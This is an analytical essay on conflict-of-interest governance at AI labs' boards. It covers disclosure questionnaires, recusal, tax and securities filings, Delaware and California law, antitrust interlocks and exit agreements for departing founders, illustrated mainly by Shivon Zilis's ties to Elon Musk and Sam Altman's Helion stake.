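> In the past three years, have you or a close relative worked for, received money or gifts from, or invested with anyone on the attached list or any company they control? Do you share a home or a child with anyone on the list, expect to do so, or have any other close personal relationship with them? Has anyone asked you to keep such a tie from this board? If a promise of confidentiality prevents a full answer, write "yes, details withheld" and call the board's outside lawyer before reading any more board papers.

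The list would include departed founders, large donors and the owners of competitors. Without the words "expect to do so", Zilis would have had nothing to report about a child until the twins were born. The question is intrusive, so the answers should go to the outside lawyer, who would tell the board only what it needs to know. In Zilis's case, the lawyer would report "a close family tie to Elon Musk" without mentioning IVF.

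She might still have answered no. But a false written answer is easier to act on than silence, and concealing a tie at a listed company can get a director banned from boards. In September 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged James Craigie, a former chief executive of the consumer goods company Church & Dwight who had stayed on its board. He had hidden a close friendship with one of its executives, including more than $100,000 he had spent on the executive's travel, while the company told shareholders that he was independent. He agreed to pay $175,000 and accept a five-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company.

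### When the answer changes

A yearly disclosure can be many months out of date, so directors also need a duty to update it. A sensible rule would give them a few working days to report a change and have the chair ask about changes at the start of each meeting.

A tie can also become more important without changing. Gold reported that in early 2023 Zilis texted a friend that she had to leave the board, writing that Musk was starting a "competitive effort" and "will recruit out of OpenAI". Her colleagues already knew by then about her children with Musk, but once she had good reason to believe he planned to compete with the lab and hire its staff, she should have told them immediately.

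### A private promise of secrecy

Zilis's confidentiality agreement meant that keeping one promise could require breaking another. American contract law offers some help. Under section 193 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary that courts often follow, a promise by a fiduciary (someone with duties like a director's) to violate those duties is unenforceable.

That protection would have been of limited help to Zilis, because she would have had to show that staying silent breached her duty to OpenAI, which is uncertain when the board was not deciding anything about Musk. If she disclosed and was wrong about her duty, she risked a lawsuit from Musk, who was both her employer and her children's father, and few directors would take that risk on their own initiative.

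She could instead have asked Musk for permission to tell OpenAI's lawyer in confidence. If he refused, she could have told the board that she had a tie to him she couldn't describe, and let it decide which papers she should see. That would probably have started speculation, but it would have protected the lab without revealing who the father was. She could also have left the board without giving a reason.

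A lab can prevent this problem much more easily before it appoints someone. The appointment letter can require new directors to reveal any existing agreement that limits what they may tell the board, and to refuse any new one that lacks an exception allowing disclosure. The exception could be a single sentence: "Either party may disclose the existence and general nature of this relationship, in confidence, to the lawyer of any organisation on whose board they serve." If Zilis's agreement kept the secret even from her father, it probably had no exception for OpenAI's board.

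### Who reviews the tie, and what the minutes record

Under the IRS model, the director explains the tie to the board, then leaves the room while the others decide whether it is a conflict. The reviewers must also have no stake in the answer. Altman was a poor choice of reviewer because Zilis was his easiest way to reach Musk. Brockman and Sutskever were executives with a similar interest in keeping that access, and Hoffman had worked with Musk at PayPal. That left D'Angelo, Toner, McCauley and Hurd, who were enough for a proper review.

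According to Gold, the only reason Brockman gave for letting her stay was that she had called her relationship with Musk platonic. She testified to a "one-off" romantic encounter after they met in 2016, and by the time of the trial Musk was calling her his partner. It isn't clear when the relationship changed, so her description may have been accurate for the rest of her term.

Even if the relationship was platonic, the board was wrong to rely on that, because a friend who is also a director's employer and the father of her children has a strong claim on her loyalty. The board would have done better to ask what she had told Musk about OpenAI since joining the board, whether he supported her or the children financially, what the agreement prevented her from disclosing, and whether he planned to compete.

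Brockman's testimony also doesn't make clear whether the board voted or whether he and Altman settled the matter in conversation and then mentioned it to the others. Minutes written to the IRS model would resolve this, because the board would have to record who had the interest, what it was, how the board investigated it and what the board decided. For any related deal, the board would also have to record who was present, what alternatives they discussed and how they voted. The board can leave out private details, particularly since a court may later order the lab to hand over the minutes.

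### What reaches the tax return

Board minutes are private, so outsiders have to rely on filings. A charity's annual Form 990 has four parts that could reveal a tie to a founder or donor.

| Part of the return | What the charity must state | Why it would miss Zilis's tie to Musk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part VI, line 2 | Whether any director, officer or key employee has a family or business relationship with another | Musk had left the board |
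| Part VI, line 12 | Whether it has a written conflict policy, requires yearly disclosure and monitors compliance | It covers the procedure, not the directors' answers |
| Schedule L, Part IV | Business deals above certain sizes with insiders | A job elsewhere and a shared child are not deals with the charity |
| Schedule B | The names of large donors | It doesn't cover directors' ties, and the public copy omits most charities' donors' names |

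Line 2 misses ties to directors who have left the board. Under the IRS's definition, a director who works for a company that a fellow director runs has a business relationship with that director. If Musk had still been on the board when Zilis joined, OpenAI would have had to answer yes because of her job at Neuralink. Because he had resigned, the tie didn't have to be reported there, though it was just as strong. The instructions also require only a reasonable effort to find such ties, such as a yearly questionnaire, so a lab that received a false answer could file an inaccurate return without being at fault.

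A yes on line 12 of Form 990 is only mildly reassuring. Federal tax law doesn't require a charity to have a conflict-of-interest policy, and a charity can truthfully report that it monitors compliance with a policy as narrow as the IRS's model.

Under Schedule L, a founder is permanently an insider, but a donor counts as a "substantial contributor" only in a year when they give at least $5,000 and the charity has to name them on Schedule B. Musk made his last payment in September 2020, so from 2021 he was an insider only as a founder and former director. Gabe Newell, who donated in 2018 and wasn't a founder, would have dropped out of the donor category in 2019 unless he gave again. Giving through a donor-advised fund weakens the rule further, because the form then lists the fund's sponsor as the contributor.

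With extensions, a charity whose tax year ends in December can also wait until the following November to file its return. Even if the form had included a question that clearly covered the twins, the answer might not have become public until November 2022, four months after the press reported on them.

### What a stock market listing adds

A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose much more. The main rule on insiders is Item 404 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what filings must contain. A company must describe any transaction above $120,000 in which a "related person" has a material interest, and a first-time filer generally has to cover about the past three years. Related persons are directors, executive officers, holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and their close families. The company must also explain how it reviews these transactions and identify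 any that bypassed the review.

Anthropic's 2026 share filing shows that a company belonging to the director Vas Narasimhan and his wife bought Anthropic preferred shares for $9,999,614, Financial Express reported. At the offering price of $83, their company's 169,770 ordinary shares were worth about $14.1 million. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chose Narasimhan for the board, and he is one of two members of its safety and risk committee, according to KSL. Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", but that description doesn't cover the directors they choose. The investment is relevant to anyone judging how he would weigh a costly safety measure, though it isn't improper and many companies want directors to own shares. Outsiders had little chance of learning about it before the filing.

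The same rule covers the salary of a director's spouse. Anthropic is now listed, so it has to disclose what it pays Holden Karnofsky, whose wife is a director, in any year the amount exceeds $120,000.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable proxies among the contracts attached to the filing. They let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to charities, which a list of shareholders would not have shown. Someone assessing a departed founder should look for similar agreements, since a person can give away shares and keep the votes. But companies may black out terms that they treat as confidential and consider immaterial. Anthropic withheld the revenue targets on which some of Google's money depends, so outsiders know that Google has this leverage but not how demanding the targets are.

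Anthropic's earlier drafts are public too. The first gave the founders no special share, and Anthropic added it in a later one, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Anthropic first submitted its filing confidentially in June but left the table of its contractual obligations blank until 2 November, National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports. It then put the total at $895.4 billion, less than three weeks before its shares began trading.

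Item 407 addresses friendly directors more directly. It requires a company to name its independent directors and describe, at least by type, any other relationships the board considered when classifying them. A tie that a director hides from the board will therefore be missing from the filing too. Item 401 helps show who chose a director, because it requires the company to disclose any arrangement with another person that led to the appointment.

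These rules would have done little to expose Zilis's tie to Musk even if OpenAI had been listed. Musk had no shares in the lab, and as a former director he was no longer a related person. Item 407 might have helped after July 2022, when her colleagues knew about the tie, but only if they still classified her as independent and recorded the tie as something they had considered.

Going public does make departures easier to follow. When Anthropic was private, its critics depended on what it chose to publish. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a LessWrong post, welcomed Anthropic's decision to list its directors and trustees on a permanent page, hoping the company would keep the page current. But Anthropic still listed Jay Kreps as a director months after he resigned. Now that it is public, Anthropic must report a director's resignation to the SEC within four business days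 and describe any disagreement with the company that it knows led the director to resign.

### Whether disclosure improves behaviour

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make the person who has it behave worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had 147 students play a game that involved estimating the value of coins in jars. Estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate estimates. Advisers examined the jars closely and suggested a value. In one of the three groups, advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimate was high, but the estimators knew this in only one of them.

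| What advisers earned money for | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

When the conflict was disclosed, the estimators guessed about $6.00 below the advice, compared with $3.35 when they didn't know about it. But the advisers raised their suggestions by $4.00, which was more than the estimators' extra reduction, so the estimators earned less. The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected their advice to be discounted, or because they felt free to do so once the estimators had been warned.

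In *Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?* (2014), Jacob Rose and colleagues asked 56 experienced company directors to make a hypothetical decision about cutting research spending, which would help the chief executive earn a bonus. Directors who imagined being the executive's friend accepted larger cuts, and still larger ones when the company had disclosed the friendship. The sample was small and the decision hypothetical, but the result is a good reason not to assume that disclosing a tie solves the problem.

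Later research found conditions in which disclosure helps. In three experiments reported in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest did so more often when they would otherwise have to disclose it. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009) that disclosure worked better when the person receiving the advice could punish the adviser. Outside the laboratory, the effect may be small. When researchers told some of 1,903 Cleveland Clinic patients about their doctors' payments from industry, those patients learned more about the payments but trusted their doctors about as much as before.

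Unlike the students with the jars, a board's members can question a conflicted colleague, get advice elsewhere, remember who misled them and exclude the colleague from the decision. A prospective director who knows that a tie to a departed founder will be disclosed may also decline the seat, as the advisers in *Nothing to Declare* often avoided conflicts of interest.

But directors also have to keep working together, which can make them reluctant to act on what they learn. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after hearing about a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. This finding supports the IRS model's rule that the conflicted director leaves the room before the others discuss the tie.

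All of these experiments studied biased advice or decisions, and none tested whether disclosure stops someone from passing on secrets. Disclosure did not make OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, more guarded with Zilis. Three months after she told him who the twins' father was, he showed her his draft reply to Musk.

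## Deciding when a conflicted director must step aside or resign

Once a board knows about a director's tie to a departed founder, it has to decide what that director may do. The options below are listed from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Note the tie in the minutes | A later claim that the board didn't know | The director still reads, argues and votes |
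| Abstain from the vote | A decision that depends on the conflicted vote | The director can still persuade colleagues in the discussion |
| Leave the room | Persuasion during the meeting | Lobbying beforehand, and whatever the director has read |
| Lose access to the papers | Learning the details from the board | What the director already knows or hears from staff |
| Resign or be removed | Future votes and any right to board papers | The director's memory and friendships |

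Recusal normally means abstaining from the vote and leaving the room. It works for decisions on an agenda, because the chair knows when the item will come up and who should leave. It doesn't address what the director already knows or hears informally, so a board that fears a leak to a rival's founder needs an information barrier.

Delaware normally entitles all directors to the same information, so a chair can't simply stop sending board papers to a conflicted director. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), a dispute over a board's legal advice, a Delaware judge described three ways to withhold such advice from a director. The director can agree to the limit in advance, the board can openly give the matter to a committee that excludes the director, or the director and the board can become such clear adversaries that the director can't expect to share the board's lawyer. Advance agreement is the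 easiest to arrange, ideally in the appointment letter. The lab can then keep restricted papers in a separate folder and log who opens it.

Removal is a matter for shareholders at an ordinary company, but OpenAI's nonprofit directors could remove one another, as they did Altman in 2023.

### When approval by the other directors protects a deal

If a director has a personal stake in a deal, the other directors can protect it from a later lawsuit by approving it properly. Under Delaware's section 144, as rewritten in 2025, a court can't block the deal or award damages against the director because of the conflict if these conditions hold:

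- Everyone on the board or committee making the decision knows the important facts about the director's interest and about the deal, including any part the director played in starting or negotiating it.
- A majority of the disinterested directors approve it, in good faith and without gross negligence.
- If most of the board has an interest, a committee of at least two disinterested directors approves the deal or recommends it.

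A company can also rely on an informed vote of disinterested shareholders, or prove that the deal was fair.

The statute doesn't require a conflicted director to leave the room, and its protection can survive even if the director votes. Recusal is good practice because it makes the other directors' good faith easier to prove, but disclosure matters more. A director who declares a stake and leaves for the vote could still lose the protection by not disclosing that they proposed the price.

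Charity law is stricter. Under section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, the directors must usually approve a deal in advance, without counting the interested director's vote. They must also find that the deal is fair, that it benefits the charity and that the charity couldn't have got better terms with reasonable effort. Musk and Zilis sued OpenAI under this section, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim in its *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) because neither was still a member of the organisation. The judge did not need to decide whether the section applies to a charity formed in Delaware.

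Federal tax law penalises insiders whom a charity overpays. The law presumes the price was fair if directors without a conflict of interest approved it in advance, used data on comparable deals and recorded their reasons at the time. Anyone who had substantial influence over the charity in the previous five years still counts as an insider, so the law covers a recently departed founder. It also covers companies in which insiders together hold more than 35% of the votes.

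All these rules concern deals that benefit an insider. They offer little guidance when a director's ally has strong views on a deal but is not a party to it, as was the case for Zilis when OpenAI's board voted on Microsoft's investment.

### Zilis and the Microsoft vote

By January 2023, when Microsoft announced its $10 billion investment, Zilis's colleagues had known for six months that Musk was the father of her twins, and they had disagreed about whether she should stay. Brockman testified that other directors wanted to remove her and that he and Altman voted to keep her (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*). "We trusted her to keep the [Musk] conflict under control," he said. Two votes were not a majority on a board of nine, so either other directors agreed with them or nobody forced a formal decision.

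After the board decided to keep her, it could have limited what she saw and voted on. Accounts of the trial don't mention any such limits or any request that she sit out the Microsoft vote. She had also approved a Microsoft deal in 2021, before the twins were born.

Whether Shivon Zilis should have recused herself from the OpenAI board's 2023 vote on Microsoft's investment depends on what she knew of Elon Musk's plans. Musk was not a party to the deal and owned no part of OpenAI. If she knew he was planning a competitor, the case for recusal was strong, because a rival gains when OpenAI is short of money. The case was weak if she knew only that he disliked Microsoft's role, since directors often have friends with views on company decisions. She voted for the investment, so her vote did OpenAI no obvious harm. But the papers for a deal of that size would normally cover forecasts, computing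 needs and the partner's rights to the technology, all of which would help someone planning a rival lab. Keeping those papers from her would have required an information barrier.

There is some evidence that she discussed the deal with Musk. OpenAI's lawyer showed her a text in which she told him that the structure was not maximum profit and that Microsoft was not in control, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. She accepted that the text existed but said she didn't remember it. Its wording closely matches Musk's public attack of 17 February 2023, so she probably sent it around then, while she was still a director. The text is hard to reconcile with her testimony that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with him. But she was defending the lab, and OpenAI had already said publicly that it limited investors' profits, so the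 text is not evidence that she leaked a secret.

OpenAI's more serious allegation is that she knew about Musk's planned competitor and did not disclose it. In her deposition, she said she resigned after Altman phoned to say he had heard about the venture, and that she told him, "if that's true, this is the time to resign". *Musk’s biggest loyalist became his biggest liability*, by Lopatto, reports that she no longer remembered the call at trial. Her texts to a friend suggest that she already knew about the plan, and also mention that Musk had apologised for causing her to lose friends. Lopatto finds it unbelievable that Musk never mentioned the project to her when they were raising children together.

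She probably knew before Altman called, but none of this shows how long before. A few days would be a short delay in a difficult personal situation, but if she knew before the Microsoft vote, she was reading OpenAI's confidential papers while aware that her employer meant to compete with OpenAI.

She left in March 2023. The Information learned of her departure from a source and from her LinkedIn profile. Altman's condition in 2018 for accepting her as a director was that she step down once she had a conflict, which relied on her to report it. OpenAI had some reason to doubt that she would, although it may not have known this at the time. In August 2017, while advising the lab, she wrote that Musk's quarterly $5 million was on hold and that OpenAI did not yet know. By her own account of her resignation, it was Altman who brought up the competitor. A lab should ask a director in this position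 about conflicts directly and often, and should state in writing that preparing a rival counts as a conflict, even before the rival has a name or any staff.

### Helion and the limits of recusal

Sitting executives can create the same problem as departed founders. Altman first invested in Helion, a start-up developing nuclear fusion power, in 2015, put in another $375 million in 2021, and also chaired its board. At the trial he confirmed that he owned roughly a third of the company, a stake worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025, GeekWire reported. Brockman owned shares too. If he and Altman together held more than 35% of the votes, the federal tax rule on insiders would cover Helion's deals with OpenAI.

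In late 2022 Altman asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Zilis testified that both men's interests were disclosed to the board and that neither voted, Local News Matters reported. She was still uneasy about what she called a "major bet on a speculative technology", and said the discussions lacked candour and substance. Techzine reports that she objected, but the fuller accounts describe only her discomfort, so she may not have voiced it at the time.

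In 2024, OpenAI signed an agreement that gave it a chance to buy power from Helion in future. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. Asked what recusal had meant in practice, he said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". That definition does not cover bringing the idea to the board and recommending it, which he had done. The federal conflict-of-interest statute goes much further, barring US government officials from recommending a course of action or giving advice on a matter in which they have a financial interest.

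Altman later proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. The Wall Street Journal reported this in an investigation that Mint carried under the title *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*. Some staff who had to assess the idea doubted the technology and stayed out of the Slack channel set up to discuss it, because they feared their comments would end up in court. Any chief executive's recusal has this weakness, because the people preparing the analysis still work for him and know what he wants.

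OpenAI turned the investment down, which is good evidence that it could refuse its chief executive. But in March 2026 it signed a second agreement, for the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035. Altman said he knew of this agreement but not its details. Brockman described the Helion deal as a "non-binding" plan for later contracts, and OpenAI has never bought any power from the company. The option may cost OpenAI almost nothing and still be valuable to Altman, because Helion cited the contract when talking to investors. Directors who considered only the cost to OpenAI would have missed this benefit to Altman. To rely on section 144, they should have known that Helion was raising money at the time and how a contract with OpenAI could affect the price investors would pay.

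Altman left Helion's board that month because the companies were starting to explore working together "at significant scale". He kept his shares and promised to stay out of any negotiations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026). Mathur's *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (2026) reported that Helion raised $465 million in June at a valuation of $15.5 billion, nearly triple the earlier figure. Thrive Capital, a large investor in OpenAI, led the round, which had grown to $500 million by September, according to Stiffler's *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (2026). Realtid's *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* reported that the US government then planned to invest $175 million for non-voting shares and that Altman still owned about a third of the company.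 At the June valuation, his stake would be worth around $5 billion. OpenAI's contract is only one possible reason for the rise in Helion's valuation, since Helion had also announced technical progress and data centres had increased demand for electricity.

While SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman asked it to invest in Helion too, and it did. SoftBank had an obvious reason to please him. Recusal from OpenAI's decisions about Helion would not have covered this request, because it never needed a vote at OpenAI. To prevent such requests, a policy would have to bar executives from asking anyone negotiating with the lab to invest in companies in which the executives have a personal stake.

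### What is known of OpenAI's current policy

OpenAI announced in March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board, that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. That version appears to still be in force. The board also said it had created an audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman. The Journal reported in April 2026 that the board had never disclosed the policy's details. The next month, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for every version of the policy since 2015 and for the audit committee's records.

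Outsiders can infer a little about the policy from OpenAI's behavior. It evidently lets an executive keep a very large stake in a supplier, and the Helion investment proposal suggests that it also lets him pitch a deal in which he has an interest, or at least that it failed to stop him. The trial produced a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman had held shares. His remaining stakes were worth more than $2 billion in total. The companies included Helion and the chip maker Cerebras, which had a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI. Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth $3.2 million.

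Another gap may be who takes over when Altman steps aside. Brockman, OpenAI's president, would be a natural choice. But he owns stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to the committee's letter. He could therefore profit from some of the same deals. When a chief executive is recused, the audit committee should choose who runs the negotiation, check that person's investments and require the staff involved to report to it.

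### Section 8 of the Clayton Act

Antitrust law sometimes forces a director to leave even when the board manages the conflict carefully. Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. A violation doesn't require proof that the person passed on information or influenced a decision.

The law applies if each corporation has capital, surplus and undivided profits of more than $54,402,000, according to the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 8 of the Clayton Act* (2026). It exempts the overlap if either corporation's competing sales are below $5,440,200 or less than 2% of its total sales, or if each corporation's competing sales are less than 4% of its total sales. A director whose two companies become competitors after the appointment generally has a year to leave one of them.

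OpenAI and Anthropic are far above these thresholds, but a new lab may not be. When Musk started xAI in March 2023, it had no product to sell, so Zilis could probably have been a director of both xAI and OpenAI that month without breaking section 8. A rival's founder would also learn most from an established lab's plans before the rival has any sales.

A company might try to avoid the ban by sending different people to the two boards. Under the deputisation theory, the company itself counts as the "person" if it chose them to act for it. The law firm Proskauer explains that both the company and its representative can then be liable. If xAI had grown large enough and had picked Zilis to represent it at OpenAI, she could have been its deputy without being on its board. Her job at Neuralink and her children with Musk would not establish that, because the theory requires evidence that xAI put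 her on OpenAI's board.

The law refers only to directors and officers, so it may not cover advisers or a director's spouse or co-parent. Whether it covers board observers is disputed. In their *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2025), filed in Musk's case, the Department of Justice and FTC argued that it does.

The agencies also argued that a resignation does not necessarily end a case, because the former director may still hold sensitive information. The law firm BCLP notes that they cited no case for this. Two months later the judge dismissed Musk's claim over Reid Hoffman's board seats at Microsoft and OpenAI and over Microsoft's observer, because both people had left before Musk brought the claim. She did not rule on whether an observer counts as a director. A lab that ends an overlap before anyone sues is therefore in a much better position, at least against a private plaintiff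 seeking an injunction.

The agencies long left companies to police themselves, according to Foley & Lardner's *An Analysis of the “Deputization” Theory of Section 8* (2023), but they have become more active. In late 2024 the Justice Department required two directors of Epic Games to resign because they also served on the board of Tencent, the Chinese technology company, according to the law firm Cadwalader. National Law Review's *FTC Continues Clayton Section 8 Enforcement Efforts on Interlocking Directorates* (2025) reported that three directors of the care provider Sevita Health resigned in 2025 after the FTC objected to their seats at a competitor. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson backed the filing in Musk's case except for an argument based on a different statute. He later became the FTC's chairman, so the change of administration did not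 end the agency's interest in section 8.

### When recusal is no longer enough

Government ethics rules contain a useful test for when recusal has become too frequent. A US agency can make an official sell an investment if keeping it would mean recusal from matters so central to the job that the official could not do it properly. An AI lab could apply the same idea to its board. Once a year, and whenever a tie changes, the board's lawyer would go through the past year's agendas and the coming year's plans and mark every item that the director should not touch. The director should leave if any of these is true:

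- The marked items include the choice of chief executive, the lab's overall strategy or its main fundraising.
- They make up more than about a quarter of the agenda.
- The director works for, owns much of or shares children or a home with the owner of a company that competes with the lab's main business, or is preparing to.
- The board can't keep the relevant papers from the director, or can't rely on the director to report changes.

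The one-quarter threshold is a judgement, not a legal standard. A board could reasonably choose one-third instead, but it should set the threshold before it has a particular director in mind.

Under this rule, whether Zilis could stay on the board in July 2022 was a close call. Musk had no competing lab, and few agenda items would have concerned him directly, so she could have stayed if she was kept out of matters involving OpenAI's recruiting and its dealings with him. The main argument for removing her was that she had hidden the tie from the board for months, although she feared for her children's security. She should have stopped reading board papers the day she learned that Musk was preparing a competitor, and then resigned. Hoffman should have left when Inflection began building its own models, well before he did in March 2023.

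For a chief executive, the sensible remedy is usually to give up the outside interest. Altman testified that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes on securing energy and computing power, so he can't recuse himself from energy and still do his job. Staying out of negotiations with Helion only partly solves the problem, because any decision about a rival power supplier also affects Helion. Leaving Helion's board ended his duties to the company but did not reduce his financial interest. OpenAI could either require him to sell the stake over a few years or refuse to deal with Helion while he holds it. Selling a third of a private company is slow and might lower its price, but he was free to choose between running OpenAI and owning part of Helion.

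### Losing the best-informed people

The main objection to a strict rule is that conflicted directors are often the most useful ones. OpenAI's leaders faced this problem in October 2022 with Hoffman, who had co-founded a direct competitor. Sutskever felt betrayed. Altman replied that Hoffman had supported the lab when no one else would, had been instrumental in the first Microsoft deal and was "generally a good board member", according to messages in *Highlights musk v altman openai*. Even if Altman was right, that might not justify giving the lab's plans to a competitor's co-founder.

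Research on drug regulation suggests that boards may lose less than they fear when conflicted directors step aside. Peter Lurie and colleagues studied advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (2006). At least one member had a conflict at 73% of the 221 meetings, but only 1% of members stepped aside. Excluding the conflicted members would usually have narrowed the margin in favour of the drug under review, but would not have reversed any vote they examined.

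In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter found that committee members with ties only to the drug's maker tended to favour it, while those who also had ties to its competitors did not. The bias was much stronger among people who served on the maker's advisory board. If the same is true of AI labs, a director who works for one departed founder is a greater worry than someone like Paul Christiano, who has past ties to several labs. But a lab with only one safety expert on its board would lose much more from one recusal than these committees, which had many members with overlapping expertise.

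A lab can often use what a conflicted person knows without giving them a say in the outcome. Altman held a large stake in Reddit when OpenAI negotiated a $200 million data deal with it, and he said the board asked him to take part because he had the most context. Other people were in the room, and the board kept the final decision. Musk's lawyer objected that Altman was leading the negotiations. The criticism is fair, because Altman could have briefed an unconflicted colleague instead. A conflicted director can likewise share what they know by answering the board's questions in writing and leaving before the discussion.

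The objection also weakens as a conflict grows. A director who misses a quarter of the board papers is no longer among the best informed, and colleagues have to keep working out what they can say in front of that director.

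## Setting terms when a founder or donor leaves

When Musk left OpenAI's board, he agreed to "continue to donate and advise". This left open how long he would do so, whom he would deal with and what information he could see. Altman and Zilis worked those things out as they went along, and years later Musk and OpenAI argued in court about what he had known.

A short written agreement could have settled most of this. A lab should negotiate such an agreement before announcing the departure, while the person still wants something from the board, such as a friendly statement or an advisory title. The negotiator should be a director or outside lawyer who doesn't depend on the person for money or work.

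### What the agreement should settle

| Point | Options | Sensible choice, and why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers and accounts | Keep, return or delete | Close accounts on the last day and get papers back within a week; an open account keeps supplying new information without anyone deciding to share it |
| Confidentiality | Fixed term or indefinite | Indefinite for trade secrets and about two years for the rest, since most plans are stale by then |
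| Advisory role | None, open-ended or fixed | A year at most, ending at once if the person prepares a rival; an open-ended role outlives the reasons for it |
| Contact at the lab | Anyone, or one named person | One director or lawyer who logs what the lab sends, so that both sides can check it later |
| Information | Public, donor reports or confidential papers | Whatever other large donors get, plus papers for a specific advisory task |
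| Contact with staff | Free, social only or none | Social contact is free and lab business goes through the named contact; nobody could police a total ban among friends |
| Recruitment | A ban, or limits on method | Limits on method only, because California courts probably won't enforce a ban |
| People who work for both sides | Disclose, restrict or choose | They choose one side within a month or so, and see no sensitive papers until then |
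| Future gifts | None, instalments or in advance | In advance and with a written purpose, so that the donor can't use the next payment as a threat |

The named contact for a departed founder or donor should not be the chief executive, since Altman sent Musk much of the most detailed material. A log of these communications would also have helped OpenAI at trial, where it needed to show how much Musk had understood about the for-profit arm.

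A contract binds only the people who sign it, so the founder's agreement can't impose duties on a lab employee or adviser who also works for the founder. The founder can promise not to ask them for information, and each of them should sign a separate letter promising not to supply it. If the founder employs a sitting director, the board has to decide whether that director can stay.

### What California won't enforce

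A lab may want the founder to promise not to start a competitor. That promise is usually unenforceable in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 16600*, voids contracts that restrain anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business. Courts must apply it to employment non-competes "no matter how narrowly tailored".

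The main exceptions to California's ban on noncompete agreements are for people selling or dissolving a business, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1076 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2023). A co-founder of Anthropic who sold all their shares back to the company might therefore be able to sign an enforceable noncompete. A donor to a nonprofit has no shares to sell, so the exception wouldn't have covered Musk when he left OpenAI.

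A lab also takes a risk if it includes an unenforceable clause in the hope that the founder will obey it. Under *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5* (Public.Law), an employer that signs a void non-compete with an employee, or tries to enforce one, commits a civil violation, and the employee can sue. Choosing another state's law may not help. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that a federal court in California threw out non-compete and non-solicitation terms in a former chief executive's contract, even though the contract specified Delaware law.

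It is less certain how these rules apply to a director who was never an employee. Section 16600 protects "anyone", and in August 2026 a California appeal court refused to enforce a non-compete against two former franchisees, according to Lathrop GPM's *California Court of Appeal Holds Post-Term Noncompete Unenforceable Under California Law*. But in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the state's Supreme Court held that restraints between two businesses face a looser test, which is whether the restraint is reasonable. A departing director is an individual with a living to earn, so a lab should assume the strict rule applies.

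California courts used to be more likely to enforce bans on recruiting former colleagues. In 1985 one upheld a former executive's promise not to raid his old company's employees. Then an appeal court struck down a ban that stopped former recruiters from approaching a staffing agency's nurses for at least a year (*AMN Healthcare, Inc. v. Aya Healthcare Services, Inc*, Justia, 2018). The judges doubted that the 1985 decision was still good law, but they noted that recruiting was these defendants' profession, so a ban on a founder might conceivably survive. Two federal courts had followed the newer approach by May 2019, according to Crowell & Moring's *A Nail in the Coffin* (2019). If OpenAI had asked Musk for such a promise in February 2018, it would probably have looked enforceable when he signed it but doubtful by the end of the year.

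A lab shouldn't replace the ban with a pact between companies. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other technology companies over agreements not to cold-call one another's employees. Altman's text assuring Musk that OpenAI's hiring would not hurt Tesla was informal, but a lab's lawyer would not want the chief executive making such a promise to the head of another company.

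### What a lab can protect

When a founder or donor leaves, a lab has to rely largely on trade-secret law to protect its confidential information. In California, a trade secret must be valuable because others don't know it, and its owner must have made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Closing the departing person's accounts and collecting their papers is evidence of those efforts. Courts can also order people to return documents. Bloomberg Law reported that in April 2026 an appeal court upheld an order requiring a company's former lawyer to return confidential files.

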